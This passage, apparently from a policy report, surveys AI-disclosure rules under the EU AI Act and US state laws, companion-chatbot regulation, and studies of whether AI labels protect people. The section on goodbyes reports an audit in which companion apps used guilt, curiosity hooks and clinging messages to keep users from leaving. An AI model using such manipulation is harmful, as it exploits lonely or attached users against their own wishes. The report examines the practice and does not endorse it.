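The final question is whether this average person would have "almost no doubt" that they were dealing with an AI. A human-sounding voice or a photograph of a smiling employee makes this less obvious, while visible mechanical parts make it more obvious. Providers can't rely on everyone having heard of chatbots, because people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one.

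The test is based on the average consumer in consumer law, but the Commission departs from that standard. If a system is open to the public, and that public includes vulnerable people who are less likely to realise it is an AI, the provider can't use the exception. In effect, the test then depends on the user who is easiest to mislead. Article 50(1) refers to a "reasonably well-informed" person, so a court might find that the Commission has gone too far. But few companies will want to go to court over this when they can comply by adding a line of text.

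Almost every adult who opens ChatGPT presumably knows that it is an AI, but EU rules might still require it to say so. In 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found that ChatGPT gave no notice at the start, only a permanent reminder that its answers could be inaccurate, which doesn't tell users that they are talking to a machine. The law firm Reed Smith's *Always read the label* (2026) advises companies to assume that general-purpose chatbots and help-desk assistants do not qualify for the EU's exception for obvious cases. A notice is probably more useful on an insurer's website, where a chat window headed "Emma" might once have connected a customer to an employee.

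Under the guidelines, the exception still covers some products, such as AI built into a home appliance that helps only with that appliance, and characters in a single-player video game where it is clear to every player that nobody else is taking part. A separate exception allows police to use an undercover AI where the law authorises it, but a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must identify itself as an AI.

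### What AI agents must add

An AI agent has to disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. Providers often can't predict whom an agent will contact, so the Commission wants them to build the disclosure into the agent's architecture and have the agent identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to encounter a person. At key steps, such as when the user authorises a purchase, the agent should also remind its user that it is an AI.

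Article 50(1) itself requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI, and doesn't mention the person behind an agent. Reed Smith points out that much of the detail appears only in the guidelines, and its *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* adds that the Commission substantially expanded the section on agents in the final version. An authority would therefore have a weak case against an agent that disclosed that it was an AI but not whom it was acting for.

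The extra duty makes sense, because a business needs to know who will pay or turn up. But it could reduce people's privacy. A person can ring a clinic and ask about prices without giving their name, but an agent that followed the guidelines literally could not do this for them. The guidelines suggest that agents could prove their identity and authority with credentials from the EU's digital identity wallets, which would help prevent fraud but make the privacy problem worse.

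### Four difficult cases

**A clerk sends an AI's draft.** The traveller emails the insurer about a claim. An AI drafts the reply, and a clerk reads it, corrects a date and sends it. The traveller is corresponding with the clerk, so Article 50(1) doesn't require a notice. It would require one if the AI sent its own replies and staff could step in but didn't have to.

It is less clear whether the exemption applies if the clerk approves hundreds of drafts a day after a quick glance. The Commission exempts only replies that humans have "properly reviewed and sent", but doesn't explain what "properly" means in a conversation. It defines human review more strictly for AI-written articles on matters of public interest, which fall under a different paragraph of Article 50. The law firm DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) summarises that standard as requiring reviewers to have the competence, information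 and time to judge the content, and real authority to change or reject it. Applying the same standard to the clerk would be sensible, though the guidelines don't require it.

The traveller asks an agent to book a table, and the agent phones the restaurant. The employee who answers is entitled to the notice even though they never chose to use an AI, so the agent should say at the start that it is an AI calling for the traveller. The agent's provider, not the traveller, is responsible for making sure it does.

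If the restaurant also uses an AI to answer the phone, no notice is needed until a human joins the call. The agent can't always tell whether a person or an AI has answered, so the safest design is for it to announce itself on every call. If the agent only fills in the restaurant's booking form, there is probably no two-way exchange, and so no duty to notify the staff who later read the booking.

A code-review chatbot that only professional developers can use doesn't have to tell them it is an AI, because they have no reason to expect a human. If the company opens it to everyone, this exception probably no longer applies, because the foreseeable audience then includes students and hobbyists. A tool that only completes lines of code falls outside Article 50(1) because the Commission doesn't regard autocompletion as interaction. A coding agent that also writes to strangers who maintain other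 software would have to tell them it is an AI, even if its own user already knows.

**A decision-support tool displays a score.** The employee who handles the traveller's claim can read the tool's score and recommendation but can't ask it questions, so there is no interaction. The traveller has no contact with the tool. Article 50(1) therefore requires no notice to either of them, even though the recommendation may determine whether the insurer pays the hospital bill.

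A chat box that let the employee ask the tool to explain the score would make the tool interactive, but it would probably be obvious to trained staff that they were dealing with an AI. Article 50(1) would still not require anyone to tell the traveller about the tool. The separate duty on deployers of high-risk systems, in Article 26(11), depends on the tool's risk category, not on whether anyone converses with it.

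Article 50(1) does not cover text autocompletion, for the same reason that it does not cover the claims tool. Yet in experiments, biased writing suggestions changed people's opinions, and most of them did not notice. The duty applies where a person has direct contact with an AI, but direct contact is only a rough guide to where an AI influences a decision.

### What triggers a notice in American states

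The EU requires a notice by default but exempts cases where the AI is obvious. American state laws require one in narrower circumstances, such as when someone intends to deceive or a customer asks. DLA Piper (2026) remarked in January that a diagram of these laws and the general ban on deception would be "a mess of concentric circles".

#### California: intention to mislead

California's SB 1001 took effect on 1 July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release. It defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all or substantially all "not the result of a person", according to Akin Gump's *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019). The law exempts companies that provide online platforms.

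The core provision, California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, applies only if someone uses a bot intending to mislead a person about its artificial identity. Their purpose must be to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a commercial transaction or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

Suppose an insurer calls its chatbot Emma and gives it a human photograph. This might show that the insurer intended to mislead people about what Emma is. But if everything Emma says about the policy is true, it would be hard to show that the insurer also meant to deceive customers about the content of the conversation. Intent would be even harder to show if a company had only neglected to add a notice.

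AB 410, a 2025 bill, would have removed SB 1001's intent requirement. Under the Assembly committee's proposed amendments, it would have covered any bot that operates autonomously and that a reasonable person could mistake for a human. The bot would have had to identify itself at first contact and answer truthfully when asked. The bill stalled in committee on 29 August 2025, according to the California Legislature's record for *AB 410* (2025). SB 1001 still had its original test in June 2026, when the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609* (2026) described existing law.

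That analysis concerned a law on customer service chatbots that the governor signed on 28 September 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the final text. Businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not present a customer service chatbot as human, and must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if it is likely to mislead a reasonable person. The June version required disclosure only if a reasonable person "would be misled", so a violation is easier for a prosecutor to prove under the final wording.

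AB 1609 also requires that if a customer asks for a human during business hours, the company make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or arrange an appointment within one business day. Consumers seem to want this. The Senate committee cites a survey of 594 consumers in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Trade groups opposed the bill, partly because it applied the same rules to very different services. Like most California laws, it should take effect on 1 January.

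#### Maine: likely confusion

Maine law prohibits businesses from using a chatbot, or any other computer technology, in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing they are dealing with a human, unless the business gives clear notice. The law has been in force since 24 September 2025, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*. The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025) shows no later amendment.

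Maine's test doesn't depend on intention, so Emma would need a notice even if her recommendations were honest. The test applies only to trade and commerce, but the phrase "any other computer technology" is broad enough to include systems that would not count as AI in the EU. An insurer whose chatbot looks and sounds like a machine could leave out the notice in Maine, but in the EU it would have to show that there was almost no doubt that people were dealing with an AI.

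#### Utah: a direct question

In 2024 Utah passed the first state law specifically on generative AI, according to Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law*. The law also clarifies that a company can't escape consumer law by blaming its AI for a misleading statement. Legislators narrowed the disclosure duties in May 2025. Under the Utah Legislature's *13-77-103 Required disclosures* (2025), a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose it if the person makes a "clear and unambiguous" request. "Am I talking to a real person?" would qualify, but "You reply very quickly!" probably would not.

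People in regulated occupations must disclose their use of AI without being asked if the interaction is high-risk. The National Law Review's examples are interactions that involve health, financial or biometric data, and those that provide personalised advice on finance, law or healthcare. The service provider must give the notice aloud at the start of a spoken interaction, or in writing before a written one.

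In Utah, a company is safe from enforcement of these disclosure duties if its AI clearly identifies itself as an AI at the outset and throughout the interaction, for example by stating that it is "an artificial intelligence assistant" (Utah Legislature, 2025). The word "assistant" alone would be too vague in the EU, but the full phrase should satisfy both Utah and EU law.

The main weakness of Utah's approach is that a customer who doesn't suspect they are dealing with an AI has no reason to ask. Its advantage is that it informs people who want to know without showing everyone else a banner. The law may be temporary. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) explains that the amendments postponed the law's automatic repeal from May 2025 to July 2027.

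### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to force people to speak as well as its power to silence them. A law that requires the announcement "this is an AI" compels speech, so a company or an individual could challenge it in court.

The free-speech group FIRE objects to many such laws. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* argues that the Constitution protects speech made with AI as it does other speech, and that existing laws against fraud and defamation cover the worst abuses. FIRE (2026) cites *Kohls v. Bonta*, in which a federal district court struck down California's restrictions on election-related deepfakes and the accompanying disclosure requirements.

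The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, raised a similar objection to AB 410. It argued that requiring notice for all chatbots, rather than only malicious or deceptive ones, served no significant interest. It added that some chatbots are a person's speech delivered by a program. An interactive page of common questions with prewritten answers is one example.

The Assembly committee called EFF's points debatable, arguing that the link to human expression is weaker because programmers don't choose the individual sentences a language model writes. It cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection might weaken as technology separates an output from human choices. The committee accepted that this reasoning wouldn't cover every case, since someone could carefully configure a chatbot to express their own views.

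But the argument doesn't fully answer the objection, because the law compels the company to add the notice, and the company has speech rights even if the model does not. The committee's stronger reply is that the notice doesn't restrict what a bot says, since the bot can discuss any subject and take any side as long as it identifies itself. Courts generally treat disclosure requirements more leniently than restrictions on speech.

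How leniently US courts treat disclosure requirements depends on which legal test they apply. The more permissive test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising. It allows the government to require factual, uncontroversial information about a business's own services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. The stricter test, from *Central Hudson* (1980), requires the government to show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the same disclosure requirement could have very different chances of being upheld under the two tests. The Supreme Court made such requirements harder to defend in 2018, when it struck down a California law that forced crisis pregnancy centres to post notices about services.

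A requirement to put a short notice on an insurer's sales chatbot should have a good chance of passing either test, because the notice is factual, concerns the company's own service and imposes almost no burden. The case for requiring a notice is weaker for a satirical bot on a social network, whose author sells nothing and may need the audience to be unsure for the joke to work. A law that covered every bot would have to be justified for satirical bots too.

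This helps explain why American laws require notice only in narrow circumstances. The Assembly committee raised significant First Amendment concerns about SB 1001 in 2018, and the final law's double test of deception makes it easy to defend but also easy to obey without giving a notice. Maine's law looks like a better compromise because it doesn't require proof of intent but applies only to commerce and only where consumers may be misled. If a court used the stricter First Amendment test, a state might also have to show that notices work, and the experiments on their effects would then be relevant evidence.

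### Who enforces the rules

| Law | Trigger | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Direct interaction with a person, unless the AI is obvious | National market surveillance authorities; the Commission's AI Office for some systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 1001 | Intention to mislead, in order to influence a sale or vote | None named | None specified |
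| California AB 1609 | A large business's chatbot is likely to mislead a reasonable person | Public prosecutors | $5,000 for the initial violation, $10,000 for each later one |
| Maine | A business's use of technology may mislead a reasonable consumer | State Attorney General | Set by the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act |
| Utah | A clear question, or a high-risk regulated service | Division of Consumer Protection | $2,500 per violation; $5,000 for breaching an order |

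For small and medium-sized companies in the EU, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the AI Office is responsible where one company provides both the model and the system, or where the system is part of a very large platform or search engine. ChatGPT meets both descriptions. An insurer that builds a chatbot on another company's model would usually answer to a national authority. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the relevant authority.

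Article 50(1) gave existing chatbots no grace period. Providers have no official code of practice for designing disclosure notices, because the EU's code on AI transparency deals with marking and labelling AI-generated content. National regulators have begun to explain the duty to companies. For example, Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, sets out the Commission's four conditions in *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*.

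No fine for a missing Article 50(1) notice appears to have become public in the first four months. Reed Smith wrote in August that scrutiny of AI-generated content was coming mainly from consumer and data protection authorities, and that a missing AI disclosure could also be a misleading omission under consumer law. An authority could therefore act against a deceptive chatbot without using the AI Act.

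SB 1001 also seems to have led to no prominent enforcement case in more than seven years. It names no enforcer, so a case would probably have to rely on California's general law against unlawful business practices. AB 410 would have expressly authorized public prosecutors to enforce it and introduced civil penalties. Some private plaintiffs have argued that a missing chatbot notice is in itself an unfair or deceptive practice. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) calls the merits of such claims questionable, though Cooley is a law firm that advises companies on these risks.

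## Repeated reminders and limits for companion chatbots

A single notice at first contact that the chatbot is an AI may be enough for someone who buys travel insurance and never opens the chat again. But someone who talks to the same chatbot every evening for six months may miss it on holiday or feel guilty about neglecting it, despite knowing from the first day that it is an AI.

People can respond socially to a machine even when they know what it is. In a 1999 experiment, Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney asked people to rate a computer they had just worked with. Those who answered on that same computer rated it more favorably than those who answered on a different computer or on paper, as though they were being polite to it. Users of the companion app Replika knew they were talking to software, but many grieved in February 2023 when the company removed erotic role play and their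 companions seemed to change suddenly.

Some lawmakers think the notice should be repeated. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, Alex Bores, then a member of the New York Assembly, argued that people know they are talking to an AI but start to react as if it were human. In his view, a reminder interrupts this before an attachment forms.

### Which chatbots count as companions

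The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". Meeting those needs includes showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over multiple interactions.

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do, as the law firm ZwillGen points out in *California Takes the Lead on AI 'Companion Chatbot' Regulation* (2025), so the definition can cover general assistants. ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations, answer warmly and discuss a break-up. The law exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, but an assistant that both drafts someone's emails and consoles them isn't used only for those purposes.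 ChatGPT is therefore probably a companion chatbot in California, even though OpenAI presents it as an assistant.

A later California law, SB 1119, supports this reading. It uses SB 243's definition and is officially named Adam's Law. According to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026), the name honours Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Legislators are unlikely to have named the law after a case they thought it didn't cover.

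The limits of the customer service exemption are less clear. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* describes a hypothetical hotel whose guests like its AI concierge so much that they keep chatting and perhaps book a longer stay. The exemption should cover the concierge, but perhaps not if guests start to confide in it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) expects continuing uncertainty, because whether repeated customer conversations amount to a sustained relationship is a matter of judgement.

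The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines an AI companion by its design. The system must be "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by remembering earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The definition joins these three features with "and", so a chatbot that never asks an unprompted question about feelings seems to fall outside it. It also excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could reasonably argue that ChatGPT isn't an AI companion in New York.

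The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) is closer to California's law but omits the reference to social needs. It also narrows the customer service exemption, which a bot loses if it sustains a relationship and produces replies likely to stir emotion. An insurer's chatbot that checks in on a bereaved traveller for several weeks could count as a companion chatbot, even if the insurer never intended it.

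### Three states' reminders

The table compares the three laws. California's column shows SB 243 as it stands in December 2026, before SB 1119 changes it.

| | California SB 243 | New York | Washington HB 2225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | November 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
| Notice for adults | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | Always | Always |
| Interval for adults | None | At the start (at most once a day), then every three hours | At the start, then every three hours |
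| Extra duties for minors | If the operator knows the user is a minor: AI notice, break reminder every three hours, measures against sexual content | None in this law | If the operator knows, or the product is aimed at minors: hourly notice, measures against sexual content and manipulative engagement |
| Crisis protocol | Prevent content about suicide and self-harm; refer users to crisis services | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal expressions; refer users | Detect, refer and prevent; includes eating disorders |
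| Reporting | Yearly to the state, from July 2027 | None in this law | Number of referrals published on the operator's website |
| Private lawsuits | Yes, at least $1,000 per violation | No | Yes, under consumer law |

California's law gives adults the least protection. Almost nobody who downloads a companion app expects a human, so the operator may never have to tell adults that they are talking to a chatbot. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the bill's July 2025 version, describes reminders every three hours that were not limited to minors and a duty to take reasonable steps against emotionally manipulative ways of prolonging use. The final law limits the reminders to minors and drops the duty.

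Even in New York, a reminder every three hours doesn't reach people who chat briefly each day, however long the relationship lasts. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), someone who chats for 40 minutes every evening for six months would see about 180 opening notices but never a three-hour reminder. The law also doesn't define when an interaction counts as "continuing", so it is unclear whether stopping for dinner restarts the three hours.

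Washington also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human or otherwise contradicting the notice. This duty may matter more than the interval between reminders. Without it, a character could insist for three hours that it is a real woman in Seattle, with only a line of small print to correct it.

The crisis protocols differ in emphasis, but all three require operators to refer users to services such as a suicide hotline. To do this, operators have to scan conversations for signs of distress, and the Future of Privacy Forum warns that they may end up retaining sensitive mental health data. The reporting rules will produce numbers that are hard to interpret, because a company that reports many referrals might have more users in distress than its rivals or might be better at noticing them.

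The right to sue also differs. New York leaves enforcement to its Attorney General, who can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law. In California, anyone injured by a violation can claim the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Washington sets no minimum sum, but courts can triple a plaintiff's actual damages, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). However, Washington's consumer law generally compensates only injury to business or property. A user who paid for a subscription under emotional pressure might recover the money, but one who became depressed probably couldn't recover anything for the depression.

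### What companion apps do when someone says goodbye

A reminder does not change the rest of the conversation, including anything the chatbot does to keep the user talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues examined 1,200 farewells across six popular companion apps, including Replika, Chai and Character.AI, and found that the apps replied with an emotionally manipulative message 37% of the time.

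The researchers identified six tactics. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon or suggested that the companion would suffer alone. Others offered something to come back for, such as a selfie the companion had just taken. A few ignored the goodbye or described the companion grabbing the user's arm. Flourish, a wellness app and one of the six audited, used none of these tactics, so a companion built on a language model doesn't have to use them. The audit can't show whether the other companies chose the tactics or whether their models learned them in training.

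Experiments with about 3,300 US adults then tested whether the tactics work. Manipulative farewells increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though the absolute increase was less dramatic because people who get an ordinary goodbye send hardly any further messages. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, but enjoyment didn't, which undermines the defence that people keep talking because they like it. The tactics also carried a commercial risk, since participants who noticed the manipulation were more inclined to abandon the app, especially when the companion sounded needy or controlling.

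The participants had only just started using the chatbot. Someone who has been attached to one for a year might find guilt much harder to resist, or might have learned to ignore it.

Washington's law covers some of these tactics, but only for minors. Its list of eight manipulative techniques includes simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, spend less time or delete their account, but it doesn't mention appeals to curiosity. A prosecutor could argue that "before you go, I have a secret to tell you" is a statement designed to discourage breaks, or that the list is only illustrative, but the drafters seem to have had emotional appeals in mind. Adults will get no comparable protection from either tactic and would have to rely on the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

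### California's limits for children

SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, goes beyond reminders. From 1 July 2027, the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day with an operator's companion chatbots. It also turns off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations by default, with some allowance for memory from age 16. Only a parent whose account is linked to the child's can change these settings.

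Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from flattering children excessively, expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. During long conversations, the chatbot must repeat the notice that it is an AI, but the law sets no interval.

SB 243's extra duties apply only if the operator knows that a user is a minor, so companies benefit from not finding out. SB 1119 removes most of that advantage by requiring operators either to determine users' ages through the state's age-assurance system or to apply the children's protections to everyone. Adults could therefore be limited to an hour of conversation if a company chooses not to check ages.

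SB 1119 may leave a gap before these limits begin. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hourly break reminder and the measures against sexual content, and gives no later date for the deletion. Most California laws take effect on 1 January, so the old duties seem to end six months before the new ones start. During that time, California may have no specific rule to stop companies from withdrawing these safeguards, though few large companies are likely to do so.

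The rules on self-harm let an operator choose between notifying a parent whose account is linked to the child's and connecting the child directly to a crisis line. The operator must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. These rules are also less strict than early news reports suggested. Lecher, for example, writes that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

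Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue. OpenAI supported the law. In 2025 the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, out of concern that it might amount to a total ban on companion chatbots for minors.

### China's approach to human-like AI

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft would require a pop-up suggesting a break after two hours of continuous use, a shorter interval than in the American laws. It would also require a reminder that the user is talking to an AI when the provider detects signs of excessive dependence. For someone who chats briefly but every day, this trigger works better than a time limit,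 though the provider has to monitor the user's emotional state to apply it.

The draft requires providers of emotional companionship to offer an easy way to exit and bars them from obstructing users who want to leave. This would cover appeals to curiosity as well as guilt, and would apply to adults as well as children. If a user explicitly threatens suicide, a human must take over the conversation and try to reach a guardian or emergency contact. Minors need a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services, and providers may not imitate an elderly user's relatives.

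These terms come from a consultation draft, and a final text may differ. The draft also includes the political content controls found in China's other AI rules. A provider that assesses users' emotions for signs of dependence would hold unusually intimate records, and the Chinese state has wide access to company data.

### Whether reminders could hurt isolated users

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026 that requiring chatbots to remind users they aren't human could do harm. People who seek out a companion chatbot already know what it is, and some confide in it because it isn't a person who might judge them or gossip. If the chatbot is someone's main source of support, such a message might mostly remind them that they have nobody else.

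Some evidence supports parts of this argument. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found in 2024 that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, but that labelling them as AI-generated reduced the effect. A reminder could therefore reduce the comfort users feel. That comfort may be important for some users. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults who used a companion chatbot credited it with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts. This figure comes from users' own accounts, with no comparison group to show what would have happened without the chatbot.

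Other findings suggest the danger is smaller. In separate experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, including among people who knew they were talking to an AI. One more reminder may therefore not take away the comfort they get from it.

Part of the evidence for interrupting long sessions comes from a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT. Those who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have caused heavy use as well as resulted from it.

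None of these studies tested a reminder every three hours in a relationship that had lasted for months, so both sides are relying on evidence from related situations. The disagreement also depends on how a reminder is supposed to work. A reminder that works by giving information is unlikely to help someone who already knows they are talking to a chatbot. If reminders work by interrupting, as Bores suggests, then "you've been chatting for three hours, how about a break?" might do just as well without telling a lonely person that their confidant isn't real. A trial could compare the two messages with no message over several months, and measure loneliness as well as time spent chatting.

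The long-session reminder has not been tested, so requiring it carries some risk. Casual users will rarely see it, so both its benefits and its harms will fall on people who talk to a chatbot for three hours at a stretch, who may well be the most isolated. The New York and Washington laws also make no exception for a user who is in crisis when the reminder is due. A break reminder seems safer for adults who clearly know they are talking to a chatbot. Washington's rule against chatbots claiming to be human protects users who have begun to doubt that they are talking to a machine.

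### An off switch or off by default

According to Domínguez de Olazábal, Article 17 of the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act recognises that autoplay, endless scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions can encourage excessive use. The article would largely leave these features on by default but require companies to let people turn them off.

The European Commission considered the opposite default, with attention-maximising features off until a user turns them on. It rejected this in its impact assessment, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal finds this reasoning hard to accept, because people can enjoy a service without wanting the company to keep testing ways to hold their attention. She also points to the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to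 opt in. That figure leaves out everyone who opposed action, so it doesn't measure public opinion.

The default matters a lot because people tend to keep whatever setting they are given. A 2019 review of 58 experiments by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults shifted choices by an average of 0.68 standard deviations. An off switch helps only people who notice the problem, find the setting and want to use it, and someone strongly attached to a companion is less likely to do any of these. Domínguez de Olazábal expects a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusing tedious and the resulting irritation became an argument against privacy law.

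The Commission's concern about the consumer experience is partly justified for AI companions. Autoplay is easy to separate from the video, but warmth and memory are much of what people want from a companion. A chatbot with both off by default might be useless to an adult who knows exactly what they want. It would be better to turn off features the user never asked for: unprompted messages, streaks that penalize a missed day, and attempts to prolong a conversation after a goodbye. A company could turn those off for everyone without making the companion less warm in conversation.

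California's law for children is close to the option the Commission rejected, except that parents, not users, can change the settings. A companion app that serves both markets may soon have to set restrictive defaults for Californian teenagers while offering European adults a switch in a menu.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the state laws on companion chatbots. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for legislation to replace them with a national standard. An executive order alone can't repeal a state law, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported six months later that states were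 increasingly regulating AI anyway.

Several proposals followed in Congress, including a June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the preemption would apply to state laws related to AI development. The companion chatbot laws might have survived, because a rule about what a chatbot must tell its users arguably governs how a company offers a product, not how it develops a model. But a company could argue that a ban on excessive praise affects how it trains the model.

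That month, the White House also offered to support federal online safety laws and age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws, as reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. A day later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had reached no consensus and that Trump still opposed regulation.

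The executive order proposed a national standard that would leave state child-safety laws in place. If Congress adopted that exception, it would probably protect SB 1119 and Washington's rules for minors. New York's notices would be more likely to be preempted, because they apply to every user and the law doesn't mention children.

The new Congress that meets in January 2027 may be more eager to regulate. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that any bill would still have to survive a presidential veto, and sees this as an opening for lighter rules. The privacy group EPIC, which has contested every federal move to pre-empt state AI laws since December 2025, maintains that neither a president nor an agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President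 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Companies preparing for Washington State's law, which takes effect on 1 January, therefore have no federal statute to justify waiting.

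## Whether knowing it is an AI protects people from its influence

Part of the case for AI notices is a prediction that people who know they are talking to an AI will be harder to influence. The prediction depends on four premises:

1. People notice the notice.
2. They believe it.
3. They adjust their trust in the right direction, becoming warier of bad advice without dismissing good advice.
4. The adjustment weakens influence that they would not want.

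The argument also assumes that people didn't already know. A notice can only remind someone who opened a chatbot on purpose.

### Whether people notice and believe it

The closest test of the EU's duty ran in the last week of July 2026, just before the duty took effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults chatted with a GPT-5.6 model that argued for one of 60 policies. Some saw no notice. Others saw a card labelled "AI-generated" before the chat and a banner on screen throughout, and 97.8% of them remembered the label afterwards.

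That figure probably overstates how carefully people read the label, because 29.5% of participants who saw no label also remembered seeing one. Almost no one needed the label to know they were talking to an AI chatbot, since 98% to 99% of each group, including the one without a label, said they had been.

People are much less sure who wrote a piece of text. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. When the researchers didn't mention an author, 39% of readers thought a human had written the message and 31% thought an AI had. When the message was labelled as the work of an "expert AI model", 94.6% believed that label.

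People believe false labels nearly as readily as true ones. In the same experiment, 89.3% of those told that a human policy expert had written the message believed the label. False labels are harder to sustain in conversation, but they still deceive many people. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some participants that their chatbot was an "expert". In comments afterwards, 45% clearly referred to it as a human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell.

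### Trust in the AI, and in people who use it

Telling people only that a chatbot is an AI does little to change how much they trust it. Ibrahim and colleagues had 2,610 people talk to a flattering chatbot about a real quarrel. Some saw a banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human", and they trusted the chatbot as much, and found it as objective, as those who saw no banner. Banners that also warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when the users were wrong reduced trust by up to 0.18 standard deviations.

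Lower trust in an AI can also make people less receptive to accurate corrections. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that the model's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed, which made the correction 23% less effective. A stronger version, with a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive beside a politician from that party, made it 28% less effective, and participants argued back more.

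The chatbot was defending the consensus among academic economists, so the warning kept some people from correcting a mistake. An AI notice would have the same drawback if it made people suspicious of good and bad advice alike. To know when to trust advice, people need help telling good from bad, and knowing that an AI wrote it doesn't help them do that.

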